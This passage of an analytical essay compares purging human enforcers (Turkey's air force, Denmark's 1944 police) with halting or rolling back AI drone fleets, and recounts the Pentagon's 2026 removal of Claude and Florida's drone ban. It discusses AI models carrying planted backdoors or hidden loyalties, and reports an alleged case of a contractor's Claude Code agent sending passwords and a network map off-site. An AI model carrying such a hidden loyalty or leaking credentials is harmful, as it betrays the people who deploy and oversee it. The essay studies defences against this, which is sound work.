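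Before the purge, Turkey's air force had 1.25 F-16 pilots for each aircraft, which University of Plymouth's *The Post-Coup Purge of Turkey’s Air Force* (2016) describes as the accepted norm in numerous air forces. Afterwards it had 0.8, a fall of 36 per cent. The Atlantic Council also states that the purge removed more than half of the F-16 pilots, a larger loss than the ratio implies. Arabian Aerospace's *Turkey faces serious test over training capabilities* relays media estimates that the front line ended up with fewer than 0.4 pilots per aircraft. Turkey doesn't publish its number of combat pilots, so the share missing could be anywhere from about a third to more than two-thirds. The purge caused only part of the shortage. In May 2016, two months before the coup attempt, the air force was already 554 pilots short, including 190 for fast jets.

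The Turkish air force kept flying after the purge. Dawn's *Depleted by coup, Turkish air force seeks to lure back seasoned pilots* (2016) cites a NATO diplomat who said in November that the purge had not yet changed Turkey's commitments to the alliance's operations. But in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pilot Shortage Abroad*, an American official said she saw "a big capability gap". Both could be right, because the remaining pilots could cover for the missing ones for a while, though the Atlantic Council reports that the strain exhausted them. A fleet that has halted every unit has no working units left to cover for the others.

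Replacing the pilots takes over eight years. A cadet needs four years to graduate, about 15 months in an operational unit to become fully certified, and then up to three years or more of flying alongside experienced pilots. Recruiting more cadets doesn't speed this up much, since each novice needs an experienced pilot to fly with, and the purge removed many of those. The United States had no instructors to spare, and American export rules limited what Pakistan, which flies the same aircraft, could teach.

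So in September 2016 the air force appealed to its former pilots to return, but few answered. Of six eligible former pilots interviewed for Dawn's story, one said he would return. The government later threatened to take away the civil licences of 330 former pilots unless they served another four years.

Some of the former pilots said the infiltrators had forced out loyal colleagues years earlier. One, who gave only his first name, Mehmet, said military doctors grounded him in 2008 for a heart condition that other doctors later failed to find. The doctors who grounded him were in jail by 2016, accused of belonging to Gülen's network. Reporters couldn't confirm his medical history. If such accounts are true, disloyal officers in a human force can spread their influence by choosing who stays, and dismissing them doesn't bring back the people they drove out.

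Turkey's purge was still going on in 2026. According to the defence minister in Daily Sabah's *Turkish defense chief says military stronger as FETÖ purge continues*, 24,008 people had been dismissed from the armed forces and 2,198 retired personnel stripped of their ranks. The authorities also removed about 16,000 students from military schools. The minister said recruitment and training had largely resolved the shortage, and the rector of the new defence university credited its nearly 67,000 graduates. The government has an interest in claiming success, but the number of senior officers also supports a recovery over about a decade. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s senior military ranks rebuilt over decade* (2026) reports that the three services had 325 generals and admirals shortly before the coup attempt, 206 after the dismissals, and 328 by August 2026.

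Turkey removed people quickly by not examining them individually. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s post-coup crackdown, 10 years on*, by an advocacy group critical of the government, describes emergency decrees that dismissed lists of public servants, many without a hearing. The grounds could include having an account at a particular bank or a child at a particular school. An appeals commission later accepted 17,960 of 127,292 applications from across the public service, or 14 per cent. Critics, including European institutions, doubted the commission's independence, so that figure is a poor measure of how many dismissals were wrong.

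Courts looked more closely at the people accused of taking part in the coup attempt itself. Halk TV's *10'uncu yılında FETÖ'nün yargı bilançosu ortaya çıktı* ("FETÖ's judicial balance sheet revealed in its tenth year") gives the justice ministry's figures for 8,725 defendants. The courts convicted 4,891, acquitted 2,870 and imposed no penalty on 964. Nobody outside the government can say how many of the people dismissed were disloyal, so the Turkish case is much better evidence about how hard it is to replace people than about how well a purge finds traitors.

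### The case for correcting every copy together

Suppose a police service spends five days investigating each of its 1,000 officers, or 5,000 investigator-days in all. If it had 1,000 drones running the same weights instead, it could spend all 5,000 days on one model, and the results would apply to every drone whose fingerprint matched. Engineers could also examine the model in ways that investigators can't examine an officer. They could copy it and test it in thousands of simulated patrols, wiping its memory after each one. They could also read its weights directly, although they would understand only part of what they found.

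The repair is just as thorough. Engineers restore a sound version with all the skills it had when they stored it, so there is no delay like the eight years it takes to train a Turkish pilot. A purge can also punish loyal officers for using the same bank as disloyal ones, a mistake that has no equivalent with drones. Once a drone has obeyed the order to stop, it can't contact allies in the barracks, as Musharraf's supporters presumably did.

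*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) takes the idea much further, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches humans at most tasks) could make institutions extremely stable. A state could store complex values digitally, use error correction to keep the record accurate for a very long time, and keep copies in many places so that the record survives a local disaster. Even crude error correction is powerful. If a state keeps three copies of a file and takes a majority vote at each position, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error there, the vote goes wrong about three times in a trillion, which is far more reliable than the way any police academy passes on its values.

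But error correction preserves whatever is in the file, including any backdoor that an enemy planted in training. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly allow for this by claiming that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt the stability. Tampering by a foreign intelligence service is intelligent action, so their claim is less reassuring to a police minister than it seems.

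Engineers also can't restore a drone's old loyalty without losing its later improvements, because the same weights hold both its goals and its skills. A mistake in the repair affects every drone in the fleet, whereas a bad recruit is only one officer.

The case for correcting the whole fleet at once is therefore very strong when the state has a version it can trust and can install it quickly. How quickly it must do so depends on what the state loses while the fleet is down.

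### Measuring the loss

Peak shortfall, total shortfall and exposure are enough to compare the two kinds of repair. Let *s*(*t*) be the shortfall on day *t*, the share of normal capacity missing. The peak shortfall is the highest value of *s*(*t*), and the total shortfall is the sum of *s*(*t*) over all days of the repair, in force-days. Exposure, as before, is the number of force-days that compromised enforcers serve.

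A hypothetical police force of 1,000 officers replaces 200 of them, or 20 per cent, at an even pace over 300 days, and each post stays empty for 60 days before a replacement starts. The force dismisses two officers every three days, so once the first replacements start, 40 posts are empty at any time, a peak shortfall of 4 per cent. The total shortfall is 0.2 × 60 = 12 force-days. If all 200 officers are disloyal, they stay for an average of 150 days after the state detects the problem, so the exposure is 0.2 × 150 = 30 force-days.

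A fleet that stops for three days loses only 3 force-days, but it loses all its capacity at once. If the outage lasts longer than 12 days, the fleet also loses more capacity in total than the human force does. Stopping every unit as soon as the state detects the compromise prevents further exposure.

| Illustrative case | Peak shortfall | Total shortfall (force-days) | Exposure after detection (force-days) |
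|---|---|---|---|
| Human force, investigators make no errors | 4% | 12 | 30 |
| Human force, investigators err at the polygraph rates | about 6% | about 17 | 36 in the first 300 days, then 0.04 a day |
| Fleet stopped for 3 days | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| Fleet stopped for 21 days | 100% | 21 | 0 |
| Fleet stopped for 3 days, restored version also compromised | 100% | 3 | 1 a day until someone notices |

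The polygraph error rates make replacing officers look worse. At those rates the force would dismiss 160 of its 200 traitors and 128 loyal officers, and the 40 traitors it missed would stay indefinitely. Inexperience matters even more. If each of the 200 replacements in the error-free case works at half the normal standard for a year, the force loses another 36.5 force-days, three times what it lost to empty posts. The fleet could then be down for 48 days before it lost more in total than the human force.

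A faster purge reduces exposure but raises the peak. If the force dismisses all 200 officers over 60 days instead of 300, exposure falls from 30 force-days to 6, the peak rises from 4 per cent to 20 per cent, and the total stays at 12 force-days. Turkey's leaders chose something close to this. Even then, if investigators dismiss only disloyal officers, the peak in a human force can't exceed those officers' share of the force. In a homogeneous fleet the peak is 100 per cent, because the state can't trust any of the units.

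Uniformity also makes delay more dangerous. A human force with 20 per cent traitors accumulates a fifth of a force-day of exposure each day, while a fully compromised fleet accumulates a full force-day. If a minister waits 30 days before grounding her drones, the fleet accumulates as much exposure as the human force did during its entire 300-day purge.

### Deciding when to halt

The minister should stop the fleet when she expects more harm from keeping a possibly compromised fleet in service than from doing without it. Let *a* be the harm from one day without the fleet and *b* the harm from one day of service by a compromised fleet, both measured against a day of sound service. Let *q* be the probability that the fleet is compromised. The repair takes *G* days, and the engineers can prepare it whether or not the drones are flying.

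If she halts the fleet, the harm is *aG*. If she lets it fly until the repair is ready, the expected harm is *qbG*. She should halt if *qbG* > *aG*, which simplifies to

*q* > *a*/*b*.

Suppose the fault makes drones misread number plates, and a day of misreadings does half as much harm as a day without drones. Then *a*/*b* is 2, and since no probability can exceed 1, she should keep them flying even if she is certain of the fault. If the fault might instead let plotters take control of the drones, with an expected harm 50 times that of a day without drones, she should halt them whenever the probability of the fault is above 2 per cent. She must then accept many false alarms, since at exactly 2 per cent, 49 of every 50 halts would turn out to be unnecessary.

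The length of the repair cancels out only if each day of absence does the same harm. It probably does more as time goes on, since criminals learn that nobody is coming. If the second day is twice as bad as the first, the third three times as bad, and so on, the average harm per day over the outage is *a*(*G* + 1)/2, and she should halt only if

*q* > (*a*/*b*)(*G* + 1)/2.

With *b* still 50 times *a*, the threshold is 4 per cent for a three-day repair and 22 per cent for a 21-day one. A state that needs 21 days therefore has to tolerate suspicions between 4 and 22 per cent, which a state that needs three days would act on at once.

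These estimates would be rough, particularly *b*, since a hidden loyalty might do nothing for years and then help overthrow the government in an afternoon. The halt has the advantage of being reversible, unlike a coup. If the alarm proves false on the second day, the minister can send the drones back up.

She also has to consider what the attacker will do after learning of the repair. The generals in Sudduth's theory tolerate a purge because they expect to keep some power afterwards, but a full rollback to a sound version would leave an attacker with no control over the fleet. In that model's terms, *e* is then so large that *p*₂/(1 + *e*) is practically zero, and an attacker who has a chance of success now would do better to act immediately. Sudduth's theory is about officers in dictatorships, and this extension to hacked machines is a guess. If the compromise could be used for a coup, it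 is safer to stop the drones before announcing the investigation.

### When a small, long shortfall does less harm

Counting force-days treats one day without police as equal to 25 days with 4 per cent of them missing, though few people would agree. When 40 officers out of 1,000 are missing, colleagues take extra shifts and most criminals never notice, but when all 1,000 are missing, nobody is left to answer calls.

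Let *g*(*s*) be the harm from a day with shortfall *s*. If a state must lose *S* force-days, it can run a constant shortfall of *s* for *S*/*s* days, and the total harm is *S* × *g*(*s*)/*s*. If harm is proportional to the shortfall, *g*(*s*)/*s* is constant and the total harm depends only on *S*. If harm rises more steeply than that, *g*(*s*)/*s* grows with *s*, and the state does best to keep the daily shortfall as small as it can and spread the loss over more days.

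The effect is large in the illustrative example. Suppose harm rises with the square of the shortfall, so that *g*(*s*) = *as*². The purge of the human force then does harm of about 0.45*a* in total, including the first 60 days as posts empty and the last 60 as they fill. The three-day outage does harm of 3*a*, nearly seven times as much, although it loses only a quarter as many force-days. The outage would have to end in under eleven hours to do as little harm as the purge. The purge does less harm than the three-day outage whenever harm rises with *s* to a power above about 1.4.

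Harm may rise less steeply as a shortfall grows. Once 90 per cent of a force is missing, losing the rest may make little difference, because there are already too few officers to stop most crime. In some jobs, even a small shortfall is serious. If one of a border's ten radar stations is down, smugglers who know which one can cross there every night. Repairing the stations gradually would leave a gap for months, whereas repairing them all at once would open the whole border for a few days.

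Compromised service also does harm, and the gradual repair involves much more of it. If each force-day of exposure does harm *b*, the human purge does about 0.45*a* + 30*b* of harm, while the three-day halt does 3*a*. The halt is the better repair whenever *b* is more than about 9 per cent of *a*, even though harm rises with the square of the shortfall. The harm may well be below that threshold if officers take bribes to ignore a few trucks, but it is surely above it if they are planning a coup. For a 21-day halt the threshold is about 69 per cent, so a state that needs three weeks to repair its fleet does better than the human force only if a day of compromised service is nearly as bad as a day with no enforcers at all.

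## Two governments that withdrew machines they distrusted

Under the halting rule, a minister compares the harm of keeping a suspect machine with the harm of losing it. Two American governments have faced a milder version of that choice. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but kept using it for seven months while moving to other suppliers. In 2023 Florida barred public agencies from flying Chinese-made drones, and many police departments grounded theirs before they had adequate replacements.

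Neither government could solve its problem with a rollback, because each distrusted the machines' maker, which had also made every earlier version. The machines also only assisted human enforcers, with Claude sorting intelligence and the drones carrying cameras. Withdrawing them left soldiers and police officers on duty but made them slower or less well informed.

### From a contract dispute to a removal order

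American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the history in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. The Pentagon's security agency had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract imposed these limits, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

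In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing among other things that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

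Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave departments that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said Anthropic would keep serving his department for no more than six months.

News reports date the formal designation differently. A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline puts it in February, when Hegseth announced it. A Reuters report in Military Times gives 3 March, and CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* gives 5 March. The legal documents support 3 March. Hegseth made two designations under different laws, and Lin's order and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) show that both determinations carry that date. Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March.

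The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same time to stop using them in defence work. CBS News, which obtained Davies's memo, dates it 6 March, though Lin's order says 5 March. Counting from 6 March, the 180 days ended on 2 September, six days after Hegseth's deadline.

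Davies alone could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for mission-critical work directly supporting national security operations, where no viable alternative existed, and the unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. A rule like this is hard to avoid, but it keeps a distrusted system running where its failure would do the most damage.

Many civilian agencies took less than six months. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it four days later. By the end of that week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models too. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to find out what depended on it and what might replace it. These agencies could act before they had worked out the consequences, presumably because their staff could still do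 tasks such as writing memos without a chatbot.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth set his deadline. Anthropic was then the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News, and the military was using Claude in the war. A source told CBS that Claude's main task was to find patterns in large numbers of intelligence reports and summarise them faster than a human analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral now at a think tank, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and might need less than four hours to prepare the next strike. He credited AI in general with this speed and said people remained involved in the decisions.

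Much of this work went through Maven, a targeting platform run by the technology company Palantir. The BBC's sources said that analysts use Maven to collect and organise satellite images, drone footage and other data. Maven passed this data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

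Removing Claude from Maven therefore took more than switching to another model. Reuters' sources said that many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one source expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software. Some users had also created AI agents to search large amounts of data and would lose them in the move. One Pentagon official said staff were already using Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude used to do.

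Some people also resisted the order. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

### Recertifying the replacements

Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test its security and evaluate it independently, according to the District Court for the Northern District of California. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations.

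A replacement from another supplier also needs military certification. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, told Reuters that this could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it could take months. If every system had needed 12 to 18 months from Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon would have finished between February and August 2027.

The Pentagon moved faster than that. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the move was about 90 per cent complete and would be finished by the end of the month. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes him as saying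 that all the Maven work had moved "months ago".

Saunders could still have been right about ordinary certification. The Pentagon may have hurried its approvals or treated a new model inside Maven as a change to a certified system, which needs less review than a new system. The estimate and the outcome suggest that a determined military can replace a language model throughout its classified systems in about seven months, if it can keep using the old one in the meantime. If the Pentagon had shut Claude down on the first day, much of those seven months would have been an enforcement gap, or at least a gap in the intelligence work behind enforcement.

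Michael played down the disruption, telling reporters that the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok far faster than either. But the users who spoke to Reuters in the spring had considered Claude superior to the alternatives, and an IT contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

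Both accounts have weaknesses. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo that justified its designation, so he had reason to present the move as a success. The users spoke anonymously about a tool they were about to lose, months before the newer models arrived. Perhaps the first months were difficult and the later replacements were good.

An official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where users couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models themselves.

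Michael did concede that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, whoever made it, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. The Pentagon now uses models from several companies, so losing one supplier should no longer leave its classified systems without any model, although the models may share weaknesses.

### When the Pentagon stopped

On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The statement came 220 days after Hegseth set his six-month deadline and 39 days after that deadline passed. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a Mondaq legal briefing, mentions a later target of 30 September, which had also passed. The BBC could not establish the reason for the delay. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former defence official, told the BBC that such systems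 are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove once integrated.

Several people told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude the week before the announcement, for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. This is compatible with Michael's claim that 90 per cent of the work had moved by September. His claim about Maven is harder to reconcile with the BBC's sources, who named Maven as one of the main places where staff used Claude, but the BBC didn't report whether Claude was still running there at the end.

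The October statement may also have been too broad. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a web post about the interview, quotes him as answering "not for sort of war activities", nor for supply chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not rule out other uses.

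An order to remove approved software may also miss copies that nobody approved. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes a WIRED investigation published on 29 October. A contractor from the consultancy Accenture allegedly connected his own Claude Code agent to an unclassified Pentagon network for about two months, and the agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If WIRED is right, the incident exposed sensitive information, but it would not show that anyone had tampered with Claude.

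### How far the Pentagon believed in the risk

Michael's memo of 2 March described Claude as a black box controlled by a hostile company that might disable it or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The government later abandoned much of this argument. Anthropic showed without contradiction that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that an installed model doesn't change by itself. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new model, which the Pentagon can test before using. The remaining worry was that Anthropic might build its own moral and policy views into a model before delivering it.

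Courts disagreed about whether this was enough. On 26 March Lin suspended the first designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The second designation rested on a law with a wider definition of risk. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation on 8 April (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026) and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

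According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Mondaq adds that the law covers interference by "any person", so the court did not require hostile intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

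If the danger lay in future versions, the Pentagon could easily have kept the copies it had already tested and refused anything new from Anthropic until the replacements were ready. But one of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Anthropic's tools throughout the dispute, including its Mythos models. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, five weeks after the designation, so at least some staff started using a new model from a company that their department had officially called a danger.

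Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic on 4 March, two days after signing the memo that called the company an unacceptable threat. He wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close here". Lin concluded that none of this fitted a genuine fear of sabotage.

The Pentagon's choice is consistent with the halting rule, *q* > *a*/*b*. The Pentagon probably thought *q*, the chance of a compromise, was small, since it had no evidence that anyone had compromised Claude. The war also made *a*, the harm from a day without the system, large. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a military would do if it believed its main AI system was working for an enemy, and better evidence of how slowly a large organisation gives up a system it depends on and mostly trusts.

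### Florida grounds its police drones

A Florida law of July 2021 required the Department of Management Services to set minimum security standards for public agencies' drones, according to a University of Florida guide (UF/IFAS). *Compromised Air Space*, an article for police readers, describes what followed. In December 2022 agencies learned that from 1 January 2023 they could use only drones from a list of approved manufacturers, and some police departments and sheriffs' offices began to cut their fleets immediately. The final rule, which took effect in April 2023, dropped the list but still excluded drones from any "foreign country of concern" and added requirements on security and data collection.

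The rule disrupted the police badly because nearly all of them used the same brand. Christopher Todd, who trains emergency workers to fly drones, estimated that over 92 per cent of Florida's agencies had aircraft from the Chinese manufacturer DJI. The rule treated every DJI drone as suspect because of who made it, so an agency that owned only DJI drones had to ground its whole fleet. This happened even though the drones didn't all run one AI model and each had a human pilot.

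The number of grounded drones is uncertain. Police Magazine (2023) reported hundreds across the state. According to DroneXL (2023), a trade site hostile to the ban, the Broward County sheriff grounded 63 drones that had cost $300,000, and the Miami-Dade police and fire services grounded 41 that had cost more than $200,000. None of these figures is an official statewide count.

The most quoted figure for the cost is state senator Tom Wright's estimate, reported in another DroneXL article (2023), that police and local governments had spent at least $200 million on Chinese-made drones. This is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. The Broward and Miami-Dade drones cost roughly $5,000 each, so $200 million would buy 40,000 of them, and a thousand would cost only about $5 million. Wright may have counted more expensive aircraft, accessories, training or drones that agencies had already retired,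 but his figure looks far too high as a value for the drones that the ban grounded.

The state's help looks more generous if the fleet was small. Lawmakers planned to set aside $25 million for replacements, which DroneXL (2025), using Wright's estimate, describes as 12.5 per cent of what agencies had lost. According to NationGraph, a commercial site, a DJI Matrice 30T costs $11,500 to $13,500 and a comparable American Skydio X10 costs $16,000 to $25,000. Even at $25,000 each, $25 million would buy 1,000 drones, perhaps enough to replace all the police drones if there were only hundreds.

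Estimates of the extra cost per drone also vary widely. NationGraph's prices make the American drone about 1.2 to 2.2 times as expensive, and Wright expected replacement costs to double. According to a 2021 federal Interior Department memo cited by DroneXL, American drones approved for government use cost 8 to 14 times as much as DJI equivalents. Different models and dates probably explain part of the disagreement. The timing of the money also mattered for small police departments, because the $25 million was still being debated in early May, after the ban had begun.

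Replacement drones did not always restore the capabilities departments had lost. At a state senate hearing in March 2023, emergency workers said the approved drones had fewer features and couldn't fly in the dark, according to another DroneXL report (2023). One witness described five failures in a year and a half, and the Miami Herald reports that an approved drone caught fire in a deputy's patrol vehicle. The Droning Company quotes testimony from Luis Valeriano of Miami-Dade Fire Rescue, which had bought its 25 drones for about $80,000: "We're starting over again." These witnesses wanted their old drones back, so they had reason to choose the worst examples.

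Police and fire departments had used the drones to search for missing people, document crime scenes, reconstruct road accidents and respond to active threats. The accounts of the ban list these tasks, but not how many searches failed or took longer because no drone was available. Officers could still search on foot and photograph crashes from the ground.

The overall loss was probably small. If drones did 2 per cent of a department's work and officers could cover half of that, the shortfall was 1 per cent. The shortfall could have been much higher for a particular task, such as finding someone in a swamp at night.

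### Why one kept the machines and the other grounded them

Florida accepted an outage to end its exposure, whereas the Pentagon risked further exposure to avoid an outage. Florida's evidence of a threat was no stronger than the Pentagon's. The Droning Company says the state offered little hard proof that DJI drones were a security risk and pointed mainly to bans by federal departments. But stopping would have harmed the Pentagon more. It would have lost its only classified language model at the start of a war, while Florida's police lost a useful tool that officers could partly do without. When *a* is small, the halting rule justifies a halt on slight suspicion.

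It also mattered whether the people setting the deadline would bear the consequences. Hegseth set the Pentagon's deadline, and his own forces would have suffered if Claude had been withdrawn too soon. In Florida, state officials set the date, and local police departments had to find the money and manage without drones. An interior minister who runs her own fleet is in Hegseth's position and will be tempted to give herself more time. A regulator who isn't responsible for the patrols may ground the fleet too readily.

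Both governments had more time than a government would have if it learned that an enemy might control its drones. Florida's agencies knew 21 months before the final rule that security standards were coming, but they did not know which drones would fail them. The Pentagon gave itself six months and took longer.

The Pentagon's solution also depended on the people between Claude and the weapons. An analyst who doubted a target Claude had suggested could look at the satellite images himself, and the Pentagon could have ordered more such checks, though they would have slowed the work. These checks are much less effective for a drone that selects and attacks its own targets, because the damage may be done before anyone sees the decision. A state with a fleet of such drones would have to ground them, as Florida did, and if the drones did most of its policing, it would lose far more than Florida's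 police lost.

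## What happened when whole forces disappeared

Some states have suddenly lost their police or soldiers through strikes, dismissals or enemy action. These cases are the closest available evidence of what a state would face if it grounded a fleet that did most of its enforcement, because the Pentagon and Florida kept all their people when they withdrew their machines.

### Denmark's seven months without police

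On 19 September 1944 the German forces occupying Denmark dissolved the Danish police, whom they distrusted. They deported about 2,000 officers, a fifth to a quarter of the force, to camps in Germany, and the others lived more or less in hiding. Denmark had no regular police until the Germans surrendered in May 1945. If nobody had taken over any of their work, the country would have lost about 227 force-days, more than ten times as many as in the 21-day fleet outage in the earlier comparison.

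Trolle (1945), in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police"), describes this from Copenhagen, where he headed the state prosecutor's office. The Germans said the police had failed to fight sabotage, but Trolle thought their real reason was fear that the police would attack them from behind if the Allies landed in Denmark, since the Paris police had just risen against them. Either way, they preferred having no police to having police who might help the enemy. The choice was easy because crimes among Danes did the occupiers little harm, which means their *a* in the halting rule was small. A government accountable to the victims would have to count those crimes.

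The courts and prisons stayed open, but the prosecutor's office was a small group of lawyers with no training in detective work. The Germans kept 100 detectives locked up at police headquarters and hoped to put them to use. The detectives took reports by telephone, wrote up the few suspects whom German patrols brought in, and did as little else as they could. For the first weeks people mostly looked after themselves. They caught thieves and black marketeers and beat them or drenched them with water, and private guard companies helped.

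Thefts rose at once. In the days after 19 September, people reported about 110 burglaries and 50 bicycle thefts a day to headquarters. Trolle believed the true number was at least twice as high, because many victims would not report to the Germans or didn't know they could, although others invented burglaries to cheat their insurers. In 1943 people had reported about 40,000 thefts of all kinds in Copenhagen, or 110 a day. Doubling the 160 daily reports gives 320, nearly three times the number reported in 1943.

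Insurance companies told Trolle that the daily number of claims had risen to three times the 1943 figure, then fallen to about double within three or four weeks. These figures closely match the police reports, but that is partly luck, because the reports leave out every theft except burglaries and stolen bicycles. A threefold rise is still believable.

The value of the stolen goods rose much more. Insurance claims normally came to between 35 and 50 per cent of premiums, but they rose to between three and six times premiums, an increase of roughly six- to seventeenfold. Thieves were emptying whole flats. One businessman lost two typewriters, and the next night the thieves came back for two more. Trolle could only advise him to hire a guard.

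Later writers have mixed up the two measures. The Norwegian criminal lawyer Johannes Andenaes used the Danish case twice to argue that the threat of punishment prevents crime. In *General Prevention* (1952), he wrote that theft insurance payments rose at least tenfold, which fits Trolle's figures. In *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment* (1966), he wrote that the number of thefts reported to insurers rose by that much, but Trolle's threefold rise is the better figure for the number of thefts.

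### Robberies, and the crimes that hardly changed

Robberies increased more slowly than thefts but went much further.

| Period | Robberies reported in Copenhagen | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 1943 | 116 | 0.3 |
| First half of November 1944 | about 40 | 2.7 |
| Second half of November 1944 | about 60 | 4 |
| Last two weeks of December 1944 | 114 | 8 |

The 1944 figures are too low because they count only reports to Trolle's office and to a new watch corps. However, he notes that crime always rises around Christmas. Andenaes says robberies passed 100 a month and kept rising. That was true up to the new year, but Trolle records fewer robberies from March 1945, even though killings and overall crime were still increasing.

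The robbers also became more dangerous. Before the police disappeared, most of them knocked down well-off restaurant guests on their way home, near the harbour or in similar places, and took their money. Now they carried revolvers, or sometimes a toy pistol or a tobacco pipe that frightened victims mistook for one. They stole taxis at gunpoint, picked up passengers and drove them somewhere deserted to rob them. Some kept a victim's identity card and threatened to shoot him if he reported the crime.

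In November a man who had given evidence about a large cloth robbery was murdered along with his wife. Trolle thought the killers most likely wanted to silence the witness. His office could not search for the killers or protect other witnesses, so it kept the probable motive out of the newspapers to avoid frightening those witnesses.

Trolle was struck by how quickly people got used to conditions they could not have imagined in 1939. They still went out in the evening, and someone who won money at bridge might joke about taking it out to the robbers.

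Small public offences increased little, because passers-by stopped people from breaking the traffic rules. But the number of people who claimed to have lost their ration coupons rose sixfold. The authorities had previously fined anyone who lost coupons roughly their black-market price, so there was no profit in selling them and asking for more. Now nobody could impose the fine. Andenaes argues that once enforcement stops, people quickly start breaking rules they feel no moral duty to obey, such as those on parking, prices and currency. The Danish case suggests that such rules last longer when bystanders can see someone breaking them, as they can with reckless driving but not with the sale of coupons.

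The effect on rape and fraud is less clear. Andenaes says that neither sex offences nor fraud seems to have increased notably, and explains that victims of fraud generally know who did it. Trolle's account gives reason to doubt the figures. Hardly anyone reported sex offences, but he doubted that fewer took place. He suspected that victims saw nothing to gain from reporting, whereas victims of theft needed a report for their insurers. But hospitals admitted very few women after rapes, which counts against the rumours of a wave of attacks. His office answered most reports of fraud with a printed form asking the victim to try again when the police returned.

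Fewer crimes were reported than before. Trolle's office and the watch corps received about 2,000 reports a month at first and more than 3,000 towards the end, compared with an average of about 4,200 a month in 1943. Some victims still went to headquarters, and many had given up reporting crimes. If a ministry's drone cameras detect most offences, recorded crime will fall on the day it grounds the drones, and the minister may wrongly conclude that the outage is doing no harm.

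### What an untrained force could replace

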